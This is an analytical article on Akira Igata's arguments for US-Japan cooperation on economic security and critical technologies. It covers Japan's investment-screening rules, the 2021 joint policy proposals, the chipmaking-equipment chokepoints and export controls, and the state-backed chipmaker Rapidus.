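# Akira Igata on US-Japan cooperation in critical and emerging technologies

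## Igata and Japan's turn to economic security, 2019 to 2021

Akira Igata is an economic security specialist at the University of Tokyo who regularly comments on the subject in the Japanese media. Economic security means protecting a country from harm or pressure applied through trade, investment, technology or supply chains. Igata argues that Japan and the United States, already military allies, should also make technology and supply chain policy together. He made this case mainly in 2021, in articles with Brad Glosserman, his co-author since 2018. At the time, the Japanese government was opening new offices and tightening its rules in response to China's growing economic power, and Igata based his proposals on how he interpreted these changes.

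### Career and affiliations

Igata studied at International Christian University in Tokyo and earned a master's degree in political science from Columbia University in 2010. *Akira IGATA*, a profile from the University of Tokyo's Research Center for Advanced Science and Technology (RCAST), lists him as a visiting professor at Tama University's Center for Rule-making Strategies from April 2017 and as a project lecturer, his present post, from June 2022. He therefore wrote the 2021 articles while at Tama, where he was also the center's executive director.

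At Tokyo, Igata heads the Economic Security Intelligence Lab, a policy research group that works on supply chains and the governance of advanced technology. Much of its work is organizing events. Its *About us* page lists a symposium with the president of Finland, an event with the RAND Corporation on critical minerals, and a seminar on the misuse of generative AI with OpenAI's head of intelligence and investigations. Beyond chips and trade, Igata's own interests include disinformation, human rights diplomacy and cell-cultured food.

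His think-tank posts are less clear because his profiles differ. He is a senior advisor at Pacific Forum in Honolulu, whose profile, *Akira Igata*, also lists positions at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, the Australian National University's National Security College, the European Values Center in Prague and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington. CNAS's *Akira Igata* still lists him as an adjunct senior fellow, as does ANU National Security College's *Project Lecturer Akira Igata*. But the University of Tokyo's *IGATA Akira*, which seems to be the newest of these profiles, omits CNAS and adds the University of Pennsylvania. The CNAS fellowship may have lapsed, while the Pacific Forum and Australian posts look current. He also advises the Japanese government and private companies, but the profiles don't specify his roles.

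Igata holds a position at the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China (IPAC), an international cross-party network of legislators who want a firmer line toward Beijing. Most profiles call him a non-executive director, but IPAC's *Prof. Akira Igata* lists him only as "Advisor". In *「経済安全保障推進法案」を巡る議論と日本経済*, his slides for an April 2022 lecture on the economic security bill then before parliament, Igata (2022) described himself as IPAC's economic security adviser. He relies on IPAC's figures for an important part of his argument about Japan's dependence on China, so he is not a detached observer on that point.

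### Basic terms

Shigeru Kitamura, a career police official, ran Japan's National Security Secretariat from September 2019 to July 2021. In *What Is "Economic Security"?*, he says that economic security has no clear definition. In practice, the term covers measures like the Japanese government's ban on high-risk suppliers in its own telecommunications networks.

Economic statecraft is the use of economic tools, such as export bans or subsidies, for foreign policy or security ends. In 2020, for example, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) offered subsidies to companies that would spread their supply chains into southeast Asia. Economic coercion is the narrower practice of threatening or imposing economic harm to change another government's policy. The standard Japanese case dates from September 2010, when a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels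 and Japan detained the captain. The Stimson Center recounts that Chinese customs officials then halted shipments of rare earths to Japan. Kitamura adds that prices soared and Japanese companies bore the cost.

Two of the tools are regulatory. Export controls require a licence to sell or transfer listed goods or technology abroad. In 2007 Japanese police arrested Yamaha Motor executives on suspicion of trying to export unmanned helicopters to a Beijing company without a licence. Other governments can also use export controls against Japan, and Brookings (2026) notes that China applied Japan-specific controls this year. Under investment screening, a government reviews foreign purchases of companies or shares for security risks. Japanese authorities once ordered a foreign investor to cancel a purchase of shares in an electric power company because they feared it would threaten the stability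 of the electricity supply.

The US and Japanese governments use the term "critical and emerging technologies" for fields they treat as important to security, such as semiconductors, AI, quantum and biotechnology. AI is typical because companies develop it for civilian customers and armed forces can then adopt it.

Japanese policy also has two terms of its own, strategic autonomy and strategic indispensability. Akira Amari, a senior politician of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), presented them in 2021 as the two pillars of the new government's policy, as Slodkowski reported for Reuters. Strategic autonomy means not depending so heavily on one country that it can apply pressure. Government support for 5G equipment made in Japan serves that aim. Strategic indispensability means making products or technologies that others cannot do without. Japan's best example is advanced chipmaking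 machinery, where Japanese, American and Dutch firms hold most of the market. That market is also a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can block others.

### Igata's account of the change

Igata's fullest open account of the shift is *Japan's burgeoning economic security strategy* (Igata 2022), an earlier draft of the article that he and Glosserman published in *The Washington Quarterly* in 2021. He starts with Japan's conflicting interests. The country depends on the United States for its defence and on China, its largest trading partner since 2007, for much of its trade. This conflict divided opinion within the LDP, whose secretary general, Toshihiro Nikai, favoured a softer line on Beijing, and within the foreign and economy ministries. In Igata's view, the division kept Japan from forming a coherent China strategy, although the internal debate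 slowly moved toward the security side.

To show the scale of the dependence he cites a preliminary count from a draft IPAC document of December 2020. It put Japan's "strategic dependence" on China at more than 700 imported goods, among the highest totals for any industrialised country. The method comes from the Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank, and a product has to meet three conditions:

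- More than 50% of the country's imports of the product come from China.
- The country is a net importer of the product.
- China has more than 30% of global trade in it.

The third condition matters because a country that buys most of its supply from China can switch fairly easily if many other countries sell the same thing, but much less easily if China dominates the world market. A count of goods is still a crude measure, because it gives a cheap household item the same weight as a mineral that a whole industry needs, and it leaves out stockpiles, substitutes and the time a new supplier would take to start production. The figure supports the claim that Japan is broadly exposed, but it does not measure how much damage a cut-off would do.

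Japan already depended on China before 2019, so that dependence alone cannot explain the timing. Igata also points to Japanese officials' growing alarm at Chinese efforts to acquire foreign intellectual property and at "military-civil fusion", the Chinese programme for making civilian research serve the armed forces. He adds that ordinary companies were producing more and more of the technology with military uses. As a result, he says in his slides, business activity now affects national security, and the security environment affects business.

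Igata considers the creation of an economic division in the National Security Secretariat, the staff that coordinates security policy for the prime minister, the most important institutional change. The secretariat had six divisions, three of them regional, and none dealt with economic statecraft. A preparatory office opened in October 2019 and the full division in April 2020. It soon had about 20 staff, which made it the largest of the seven. Kitamura, who set it up, put an official from METI in charge, with senior staff from the finance, internal affairs and foreign ministries and the police. Igata notes that the division in effect became a "corona team" at first because of the pandemic.

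The defence and foreign ministries feared the plan would reduce their influence, and critics suspected that giving economics more weight would become an excuse to go easy on China. The critics cited the government's reluctance to postpone a state visit by Xi Jinping planned for April 2020. Igata thinks the later measures answer this complaint, and most of them did restrict dealings with China or prepare for trouble with it.

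### The 1% rule

The best-known of those measures is the revision of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Igata says it lowered the threshold for regulatory approval of foreign investments from 10% of a company's shares to 1%, though the official rules are more specific.

According to the Japanese Ministry of Finance's *Rules and Regulations of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (2020), the 1% figure applies only to shares of listed companies in business sectors that the government has designated. There were 155 such sectors, out of 1,465 in Japan's standard industrial classification. A foreign investor who wants to reach 1% of such a company must notify the government beforehand and wait for clearance. The wait is 30 days by default, though ministers can shorten it or extend it to four months. For unlisted companies, the duty to notify applies from the first share, according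 to the ministry's *Mandatory Notification of Foreign Investors* (2023).

Igata's account leaves out the exemptions. Foreign banks, insurers and asset managers can buy any amount of a listed company without prior notice if they take no board seat, do not propose selling off the sensitive business and do not seek access to confidential technology. Other private investors have the same exemption outside the "core" sectors, which include weapons, nuclear facilities and dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses). Inside the core sectors, they are exempt for stakes below 10% if they also keep away from the committees that run the sensitive business and do not make written demands of the board. The old 10% threshold therefore still largely applies to passive private investors. State-owned enterprises get no exemption unless the ministry has accredited them.

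The Ministry of Finance's *Foreign Investment Screening System Annual Report (FY2024)* presents the 2019 revision as both a loosening and a tightening, since it added exemptions as well as lowering the threshold. The revision took full effect in June 2020. An early test of the exemptions came in March 2021, when the Chinese technology company Tencent took 3.65% of Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce and mobile phone group. The stake was well above the 1% threshold, but Tencent described it as a pure investment and filed no prior notification. Kitamura, still head of the secretariat, learned of the deal from the front page of a newspaper. He later called the exemption a loophole, and the government narrowed it in 2025.

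### Politicians or officials?

Igata attributes many of these initiatives to politicians rather than bureaucrats. His main evidence is an LDP policy group, the Strategic Headquarters on the Creation of a New International Order, which in December 2020 recommended action in 16 areas, from supply chains to food security. He also points to the Japan Parliamentary Alliance on China, IPAC's Japanese counterpart, whose members came from most of the main parties and pressed for sanctions on human rights abusers. In his slides, he goes back to May 2019, when another group of LDP legislators proposed a Japanese version of the US National Economic Council, the White House body that coordinates economic policy. He credits one of the party's proposals with prompting ministries to open economic security desks.

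The Japan Times (2021) expected the government of Fumio Kishida, who became prime minister that October, to base its policy on the proposals of the LDP headquarters, which Amari chaired. Parliament passed an economic security law in May 2022. Igata maintains that its outline was already fixed under Kishida's predecessor, Yoshihide Suga.

Wijaya and Hayes (2023), in *State Transformation and Social Forces Under the Shadow of Economic Security*, take the opposite view of economic security's origins. They call it a "bureaucrat-made strategy", meant to get ministries out of their silos, and trace it to new units that METI and the foreign ministry created in 2019. They make the point in passing and do not argue it against Igata, but other evidence supports them. The economic division opened eight months before the LDP's 16-point paper, so that paper cannot have led to it, though the May 2019 proposal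 might have. In *アジアの地域統合とグローバルエコノミー*, a November 2019 talk on Asian integration, Hosaka (2019), a METI director-general, was already saying that Japan needed economic policy integrated with security.

Some of the ideas came from outside both groups. Murayama (2020), in *日本の技術経済安全保障政策*, a study of Japan's technology security policy, records that "strategic indispensability" came from a think-tank report of April 2020. Within months, the government had included the idea in its annual economic policy outline and the LDP headquarters had also taken it up.

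Igata's claim is strongest for the agenda of late 2020 and 2021, when the party was setting out what a law should contain. It is weaker for the first offices and for investment screening, which officials were working on early. The two camps are also hard to separate, since Kitamura was a civil servant but had spent the last nine and a half years of his career in the prime minister's office.

### The American model

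Igata also writes that many of the Japanese measures "will look familiar to US experts" because one aim of the reforms was to keep Tokyo closely aligned with Washington on matters such as telecommunications networks and illicit technology transfer. By his account, conversations with officials of the US National Security Council and National Economic Council shaped the structure of the economic division, so that each side would have an obvious counterpart. Shortly after the division opened, the two governments announced a dialogue on economic security, with the division's head leading for Japan. Igata's proposals for joint policy build on this cooperation.

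The investment rules fit the claim fairly well. In 2018 the United States passed a law widening the powers of the committee that reviews foreign investment, together with a companion law on exports of emerging technology. Hosaka discussed both in his 2019 talk, and Kitamura calls the American changes a reference for Japan. Japan's motive was partly defensive. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2019), a Tokyo law firm, told clients that the government feared Japan would look like the "only loophole" once its partners had tightened their rules. Those partners included the European Union, however, and the finance ministry lists the EU's 2019 regulation beside the American law as background to the revision. Several governments were moving toward similar rules, and the United States moved first.

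Yongtao Gui of Peking University also sees a resemblance, describing Japan as "imitating and following the US", but adds that Japan protects its own indispensable industries and tries to balance preventing technology leaks against continuing to export to China. Wijaya and Hayes object to explaining the policy as economic statecraft, and cite Igata and Glosserman among the scholars who do so. They argue that this literature overlooks what happened inside Japan, where security and economic ministries took on each other's work and industrial and military interests regrouped around the new agenda. On their account, Japanese policymakers reworked the American framework to suit domestic purposes rather than simply adopting it.

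Japan's concern with economic security is also older than the American laws. *Economic Security and the Revival of Industrial Policy in Japan*, from the Japanese government-affiliated research institute RIETI, says the idea entered Japanese policymaking during the oil crises of the 1970s, when it meant free trade, good diplomatic relations and secure supplies of energy and food. But Igata can fairly trace to the United States the form of several newer measures, above all the economic division, and the intention that the two governments should be able to use them together.

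## The 2021 proposals for a joint technology policy

Igata argued for joint policy in three texts published in 2021. In April he published a chapter on why technology had become a security matter, which ended with a call for a dialogue with Washington. In July he and Glosserman expanded that call into a list of joint projects in the Foreign Affairs article *Japan Is Indispensable Again*. Their Washington Quarterly article later that year gave the fullest version, with six recommendations. These count as joint work, although the open draft carries only Igata's name.

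### The Pacific Forum chapter

Igata's chapter opens *21st Century Technologies, Geopolitics, and the US-Japan Alliance*, edited by Glosserman, Pryor and Aizawa (2021). The volume followed ten online panels that Pacific Forum ran in October 2020 with Tama University and other partners.

Igata writes that only a few technologies used to be dual-use, so governments could identify and control them. Now nearly every emerging technology has some possible military use. Automated driving systems can steer military drones, 3D printers can make weapons, and do-it-yourself biology could produce biological weapons. He concludes that the idea of "dual use" is obsolete. He thinks Chinese law adds to the problem because it requires every Chinese company and individual to cooperate with state intelligence gathering.

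If everything is potentially dual-use, officials need some other test of what to control, and Igata doesn't offer one. The volume's key findings, which are the organisers' views and not his, include a warning that controlling too many technologies would hold back innovation.

Igata does describe how the Japanese government was dividing up the work. Its innovation strategy had four parts: knowing which technologies pose threats or could counter them, developing those technologies, protecting them, and applying them in society. AI and quantum technology come up in several of these:

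- To know and apply, the government was considering a "Japanese version of the RAND corporation", after the American policy research institute. It would survey research in companies, universities and government and recommend security uses for fields such as AI and quantum computing.
- To develop, METI had requested nearly 100 billion yen for fiscal 2021 for a programme that included research on AI, materials and sensors. The communications ministry wanted another 73 billion yen for fields including AI, 5G and quantum cryptography.
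- To protect, Japan had to block four routes by which technology leaks abroad: people, products, money and cyberattacks. On the first of these, it had begun to require researchers with government grants to disclose foreign funding.

The government was also reportedly considering a new export-control group for AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and hypersonics. Its members would be countries that have these technologies, such as Japan, the United States, Germany, Britain and the Netherlands. The group would work alongside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the existing international forum for controls on arms and dual-use goods, but act faster. Igata reports this plan without explicitly endorsing it. The think tank CSIS later similarly wrote in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* that the existing multilateral system was too inflexible and slow for the controls Washington wanted.

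Igata's own, more modest recommendation was that Japan start with bilateral talks and move to a larger forum later, because most countries had only begun to form economic security policies. He thought a Japan-US dialogue should include companies as well as officials. He proposed no specific joint project on AI or quantum research here or in the draft of the later article.

### The six recommendations

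By July the dialogue had become a proposal for a formal committee. Igata and Glosserman thought economic security was too important to remain a side item at alliance meetings. The two countries' foreign and defence ministers already met as the Security Consultative Committee, and they wanted an equivalent ministerial Economic Security Consultative Committee. It would share intelligence, look for ways to cooperate and press other countries to coordinate. Igata and Glosserman considered regular meetings between the two countries' foreign policy, economic and intelligence agencies equally important. The governments held a similar ministerial meeting, the Economic 2+2, in July 2022.

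Sharing intelligence would be harder than scheduling meetings because Japan was still considering a private-sector security clearance system that would let officials share threat information with companies. The organisers of the 2020 panels called better procedures for classified information a "vital step" for Japan.

The 2021 proposals also included an annual conference on economic security. Defence officials already had the Shangri-La Dialogue (Asia's yearly defence summit) and the Munich Security Conference, but officials responsible for economic security had no comparable event. A conference would help them get to know each other and agree on what the problems were, without committing any government to act.

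Their third proposal was to give more money and political support to the Blue Dot Network, through which the United States, Japan and Australia certify high-quality infrastructure projects. Many southeast Asian countries badly need infrastructure, and Igata says Chinese aid is often their only viable option. Certification may reassure investors but does not fund construction, so the authors wanted the US International Development Finance Corporation, which Washington created in December 2019 to consolidate its overseas aid agencies, to take the lead.

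Igata also points out that Japanese companies and investors put $102.3 billion of direct investment into southeast Asia between 2013 and 2018, nearly twice China's $52.8 billion. This is consistent with the claim about Chinese aid, because direct investment includes factories and other private businesses, and a country can receive plenty of it and still struggle to finance a railway.

The fourth recommendation was that democracies reduce their dependence on authoritarian countries, above all China, so that Beijing would have less to threaten them with. Besides the halt in rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010, the Stimson Center lists Chinese restrictions on bananas and pineapples from the Philippines in 2012, on Australian wine and other goods in 2017 and 2020, and on Lithuanian exports in 2021. Igata and Glosserman wanted each government to measure its reliance on China, including for tourists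 and foreign students, and to give companies and the public incentives to reduce it. They did not estimate the cost. The panel organisers estimated the gap in manufacturing costs between the United States and China at 60–70%, and concluded that moving low-cost production out of China made little sense on short-term cost alone.

The authors also called for joint innovation, because economic statecraft only works for a country with a strong economy. The two economies would first need to recover from the pandemic. The governments would then need to agree on which technologies matter, so that they could promote them while protecting the intellectual property. Quantum research shows why this could be difficult. According to the panel organisers, Japan was prioritising quantum communications, which might make encrypted messages more secure, while the United States was focusing on quantum computing,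 which could threaten that security. The organisers thought it was too early for broad international standards and suggested limited cooperation among allies.

The remaining recommendation was to develop the means to deter economic coercion. It is the most ambitious of the six and depends most on other countries.

### Deterrence and chipmaking equipment

China also depends on other countries for some goods, so Igata and Glosserman wanted Japan, the United States and like-minded governments to identify those goods, then warn Beijing of possible countermeasures if it used coercion. If Beijing believed the warning, it would expect coercion to do China more harm and might decide against it.

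Their example, the most advanced chipmaking equipment, comes from Khan (2019), *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to Khan, Japan, the United States and the Netherlands together had more than 90% of the market for all chipmaking equipment, and six companies alone had 78%.

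| Company | Country | Share of world market | China's share of company revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | United States | 18.8% | 30% |
| ASML | Netherlands | 17.6% | 15% |
| Lam Research | United States | 16.8% | 16% |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | 16.7% | 18% |
| KLA-Tencor | United States | 6.4% | 16% |
| Nikon | Japan | about 2% | 28% |

The tightest chokepoint is photolithography, the step in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which cost over $100 million each and are needed to make the most advanced chips. Only ASML and Nikon made the next most advanced type, immersion machines. American and Japanese companies dominated other advanced tools, including those that deposit thin layers of material on the silicon and those that etch parts of the layers away.

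Given these market shares, most threats by a single country would fail. China could buy immersion machines from Nikon if the Netherlands stopped selling them, or from ASML if Japan did. A Japanese ban on etching tools would send Chinese customers to American suppliers. In each case the country that acted would lose sales to its allies. The United States had the largest share of the overall market but no company selling the essential lithography machines. EUV is the exception, since a Dutch ban alone would cut off the supply.

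Khan estimated that if all three countries withheld their advanced tools, Chinese factories would eventually be unable to make chips better than the 90-nanometre generation. Manufacturers typically make leading AI chips at 16 nanometres or below. The necessary export-control lists largely existed already, since the Wassenaar Arrangement covered lithography equipment for 45 nanometres and below. But governments often granted licences, so the three governments had to agree to refuse them.

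Washington can act alone by using its foreign direct product rules, which let it claim authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would require the government to use these rules if allies did not match US equipment controls within 150 days, though it allows a waiver for further negotiation. In CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), Egan and Nie support the bill and consider the strain on diplomatic relations justified. They also recognise that it is hard to get allies to cooperate, because restrictions work only if all the countries act together and none wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market.

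European governments object to the pressure. According to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on Politico's coverage, five EU countries backed Dutch opposition to the bill on November 30. The EU's trade chief said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Igata and Glosserman had called a broad multilateral approach "essential for success". The dispute suggests that Washington can force some cooperation, but that doing so damages the relationships a joint threat would need.

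Khan also had a different aim from Igata and Glosserman. Khan was considering a standing ban that would keep China from making advanced chips, whatever else Beijing did, while Igata and Glosserman wanted to hold a ban in reserve as a deterrent. The two policies conflict, because a government cannot threaten to withhold a machine that it already refuses to sell. Japan and the Netherlands joined the United States in standing controls in 2023. Events since then therefore provide evidence about the cost of withholding equipment, but little about whether the threat would have deterred China.

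Toolmakers have borne some of that cost, but China remains a large market for them. Wang (2026), in *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers*, reports that five major Japanese toolmakers' combined sales in China fell 12% in the year to March 2026. The fall followed a boom in which China provided 50% of Tokyo Electron's sales in the second quarter of 2024. By early 2026 that share was 27%, still well above the 18% that Khan had reported. Lam Research said in October that US licence rules had already reduced its Chinese revenue, though China still made up 35% of its quarterly sales, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). CSET has argued that toolmakers' revenues should recover in the long run as the United States and its allies build new chip factories. Until then, each government would have to persuade its own companies to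 accept the losses, and Igata and Glosserman did not say how the allies would share them.

Chinese substitution is a more serious problem for the argument. China's equipment market barely shrank in 2025, so weak demand cannot explain the Japanese companies' losses. The ifeng article *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026), a Chinese account of Nikkei newspaper reporting, gives figures from the research firm MIR that suggest local competitors caused them. Chinese toolmakers' share of spending on equipment for making circuits on silicon rose from 10% in 2021 to 21% in 2025, and their share in etching rose from 10% to 37%.

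Lithography has held up much better. Khan predicted in 2019 that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade. In *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, Tavenner (2026) found that lithography was still one of China's weakest areas, but that China was making steady gains in other tools, including deposition and etching, which Khan had considered secondary chokepoints. The allies' threat is therefore weakening in deposition and etching but remains strong in lithography.

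Analysts dispute how much of this the export controls caused. China had made chip self-sufficiency a goal by 2015, well before the 2023 controls, but Egan and Nie acknowledge that US restrictions intensified the effort. They add that selling and servicing foreign machines also helps China, because its engineers learn from them. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in a 2025 critique of US export controls that restrictions on AI chips give Chinese companies more reason to replace American suppliers, but it supports the joint controls on the most advanced chipmaking equipment. The controls probably sped up substitution, but China would have pursued it anyway.

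Khan also warned that China could retaliate, and Japan is badly placed to absorb that. It depends on China for many imports, and its chokepoint in chipmaking did not stop Beijing from applying export controls aimed at Japan in 2026. The Atlantic Council notes that Japan designed its economic security tools to work with partners, mainly the United States, so a Japanese threat would also depend on American support. The deterrence plan therefore relies on the authors' other proposal, to reduce dependence on China, because until then Beijing could answer a cut-off with one of its own. But diversification takes years, and China is meanwhile replacing foreign equipment.

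### Japan as a setter of standards

Igata wanted Japan to influence the region by shaping its rules as well as through what Japan could withhold. He saw China's Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad, as partly an attempt to rewrite international rules in China's favour. Japan's answer was the "Free and Open Indo-Pacific", Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's framework for regional cooperation based on connectivity and the rule of law. Igata thought Japan should be a "rule-maker" within this framework, especially for infrastructure, because ports, power grids and cities increasingly run on digital systems.

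His most practical proposal was for Japan to promote high cybersecurity standards through its development aid and build them into projects from the start. Japan controls its own aid budget, so it could do this without a treaty. He also hoped Japan would export its experience with "smart cities", which use sensors and data to manage services such as traffic. Japan had over 200 such projects under way and had been working with southeast Asian governments on theirs since 2018. It could also share its expertise in disaster planning, in a region where the UN put losses from natural disasters at nearly $675 billion a year.

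These systems need data, so strict limits on data transfers can stop them from working well. At the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka, Abe promoted "data free flow with trust", the idea that data should cross borders freely as long as people can trust that it is secure. Igata called the concept a work in progress. He also pointed to Japan's "information banks", which aim to let consumers protect their personal data while allowing smart cities to use it.

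A paper in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Publication of working papers for the SPF project* supports his view of Japan's position. It describes Japan as a leader in writing digital trade rules, with an approach in line with American priorities. But it also says allies face significant challenges in coordinating, because each country has its own domestic priorities and its own balance to strike with China. Price may be an even bigger obstacle. The organisers of the 2020 panels thought the main problem for Japan and the United States in 5G was that they had no attractive alternative to China's very cheap equipment. A better standard would not by itself give poorer countries an alternative they could afford.

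## Chip partnerships and Rapidus

About a year after Igata and Glosserman's first joint article of 2021, Japan had passed an economic security law and held a ministerial meeting with the United States on economic security. Controls on chipmaking equipment followed in 2023, then a security clearance law and a broad leaders' statement in 2024. Some of these measures resemble the 2021 proposals, but there is no evidence that the articles caused them. The most ambitious joint project of the period is Rapidus, the Japanese state-backed chipmaker founded in 2022 to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips with technology from IBM.

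### The 2022 law and the Economic 2+2

The Economic Security Promotion Act of May 2022 has four pillars. Ken Jimbo of Keio University describes them in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *How Japan is building on U.S. policy for economic security*:

- strengthening supply chains for critical materials
- securing core infrastructure
- promoting the development of key advanced technologies
- keeping patents secret when the technology has sensitive military uses

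The supply chain pillar has mattered most for chips. The government designated semiconductors as a critical material in December 2022. A chip company can now apply for subsidies and low-interest loans once METI approves its supply plan, as the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Spotlight on Japan* explains. According to CSIS's *Japan Seeks to Revitalize Its Semiconductor Industry*, the subsidies cover up to a third of capital costs. In return, the company must produce in Japan for at least ten years and serve domestic customers first in a global shortage.

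These rules serve the same purpose as Igata and Glosserman's call to depend less on China. But a January 2025 paper by Armstrong, Solís and Urata, *Economic security and new industrial policy*, found that Japan had made "little headway" in reducing its dependence on China for critical products.

Igata and Glosserman also wanted the two governments to agree on which technologies matter. Jimbo notes that the 20 fields Japan reportedly planned to fund under the new law mostly matched 14 fields that Washington had listed for export control, though Japan added a few of its own, such as energy storage. The overlap suggests that Tokyo wanted to align with Washington, but Japan started from an American list rather than one the two governments had negotiated.

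The US-Japan Economic Policy Consultative Committee, known as the Economic 2+2, first met in Washington on 29 July 2022. Igata and Glosserman had proposed a ministerial committee like this one with nearly the same name, the Economic Security Consultative Committee. In a joint statement quoted by The Japan Times, the ministers said they intended to promote and protect critical and emerging technologies through means including research and export controls.

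The match is less close on intelligence, because a meeting of foreign and industry ministers does not provide the regular contact between intelligence agencies that Igata and Glosserman also wanted. The similar format is also weak evidence of influence, because anyone looking for a model would have thought of the existing committee of foreign and defence ministers. Officials were already building other channels too, and in May 2022 the two governments had agreed on principles for semiconductor cooperation and set up a task force on next-generation chips.

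CSIS points out that earlier US-Japan accords of this kind often had little practical effect. The July meeting did have a concrete result, as Japan announced the Leading-Edge Semiconductor Technology Center, a public research centre for advanced chips modelled on a planned American one. Jimbo wanted the 2+2 to go further, with Washington using it to negotiate its export blacklists with allies instead of deciding them alone.

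### Equipment controls, clearances and the leaders' statement

In 2023 Japan placed export controls on 23 types of chipmaking technology, roughly in parallel with American rules. The commercial risk was clear beforehand. In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), a reporter reminded the minister that China had accounted for 33% of Japanese toolmakers' overseas sales in fiscal 2021. The controls required the same kind of agreement with Washington and The Hague as Igata and Glosserman's deterrence plan, but they were a standing ban, while the plan relied on a threat held in reserve.

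Some in the Japanese industry were reluctant to follow Washington. In March 2023 Yasumitsu Orii, a senior executive at Rapidus, called the US controls "too aggressive" and said Japan and Korea should respond to them together. Rapidus depends on an American licence, so his remark shows that commercial interests can diverge even within a joint project.

Japan passed the clearance law in May 2024, and it took effect a year later. It lets the government vet company employees as well as officials before giving them access to sensitive economic information, such as weak points in supply chains. Japan's older secrecy law mainly covered defence, diplomacy and counter-terrorism. The new system removes one obstacle to the intelligence sharing that Igata and Glosserman had proposed, although it does not oblige Washington to share information with people who hold a clearance.

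Joint research had meanwhile spread beyond chips. The Japan Times reported that the two governments agreed in January 2023 to extend their cooperation to AI and biotechnology. In April 2024, President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Kishida issued a joint statement in Washington that covered AI, quantum technology and semiconductors. They also welcomed $110 million, largely from companies, for AI research partnerships that pair the University of Washington with the University of Tsukuba and Carnegie Mellon with Keio. These partnerships go further than the 2021 texts, in which Igata called for joint innovation but named no AI project.

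### IBM's design and the work at Albany

"2-nanometre" names a generation of chipmaking, and no part of the chip has to measure exactly 2 nanometres. Each generation generally fits more transistors into the same area. A transistor is a tiny switch with a gate that turns the current on and off. In the previous design, the gate wraps around three sides of a raised fin of silicon. In a 2-nanometre chip, it surrounds a stack of thin silicon sheets on all sides, which controls the current better and allows a smaller transistor. IBM Research's *Leading the future of semiconductors in Japan* projects that 2-nanometre chips will perform 45% better than 7-nanometre ones, or be 75% more energy-efficient.

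IBM announced a prototype chip in May 2021 but needed a partner to manufacture it in volume. In *Japan Bets on Rapidus in Chips Race*, a June 2023 interview with Takenaka, senior METI official Kazumi Nishikawa said that IBM had asked for help with this and that Rapidus was the result. He considers the prototype a joint achievement because IBM, Tokyo Electron and other companies had worked together in Albany, New York, for about twenty years. By his account, the research partnership is much older than Japan's economic security policy.

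IBM licenses the 2-nanometre technology to Rapidus and lets its engineers use an EUV lithography machine at Albany. The engineers learn to run the EUV process there and work with IBM's researchers to turn the prototype into something a factory can make repeatedly. Toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials have staff at the same site. The plan was for the engineers to return to Japan after about two years and set up a pilot line in Chitose, Hokkaido. The Belgian research centre Imec also contributes EUV expertise, and ASML supplies the machines in Hokkaido.

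It is disputed whether Rapidus is a government project. Nishikawa says its president, Atsuyoshi Koike, and its chairman, Tetsuro Higashi, founded it themselves and approached the eight companies that invested, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank. But Higashi had chaired the METI panel that drafted Japan's semiconductor strategy, and CSIS says the US government encouraged the venture. A limited search in Japanese and English found no remarks by Igata on Rapidus, chip subsidies or the 2023 equipment controls.

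IBM could not give Rapidus experience in mass-producing 2-nanometre chips. CSIS warned in 2023 that Japan's most advanced factories made 40-nanometre chips and were about ten years behind TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea, the two leading manufacturers. Chipmakers learn from each generation how to make the next, and Rapidus planned to skip several. CSIS saw no sign that TSMC or Samsung would share its know-how. Responding to similar doubts, Nishikawa said the plan would be unrealistic for a company starting from nothing, but that twenty years of work at Albany would save Rapidus much of the development time.

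### Who pays

The Japanese state has paid for nearly all of Rapidus. The table lists the main funding decisions, based on Nishikawa's figures and reports by the Taipei Times (2024), BTW Media's *Japan approves 4bn more for Rapidus chips* and TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026).

| Date | New state support (yen) | Total state support (yen) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 70 billion | 70 billion |
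| April 2023 | 260 billion | 330 billion |
| April 2024 | up to 590 billion | up to 920 billion |
| April 2026 | 631.5 billion | 2.354 trillion |
| June 2026 | 150 billion, in shares | 2.6 trillion |

The totals imply roughly another 800 billion yen of research support between April 2024 and April 2026, and some earlier share purchases. Private investors had put in about 160 billion yen by February 2026. In 2023 CSIS cited an estimate that Rapidus would need about 5 trillion yen to begin mass production. The state has provided around half of that amount.

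METI releases the money in stages and reviews progress before each one. For the first 70 billion yen, Rapidus had to obtain the IBM licence at a reasonable cost, secure the cooperation of Imec and ASML, and produce a concrete plan for the pilot line. Those conditions were sensible for a new company, but they didn't require Rapidus to show that it could make or sell chips. Nishikawa expected private finance to cover more of the cost as mass production approached. That has barely happened, and in October 2026 the economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, said the government would keep supporting Rapidus until it was financially viable.

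### Prototypes, customers and the 2027 target

Rapidus started its pilot line in April 2025, and its first 2-nanometre transistors worked that July. The next step was SRAM, the fast memory inside every advanced processor. A processor has many millions of SRAM cells, each usually made of six transistors, so small differences between transistors can make the memory fail even if they hardly matter in a single test device. In the November article *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, Shilov (2026) described memory as a considerably greater challenge for the company than the transistors had been.

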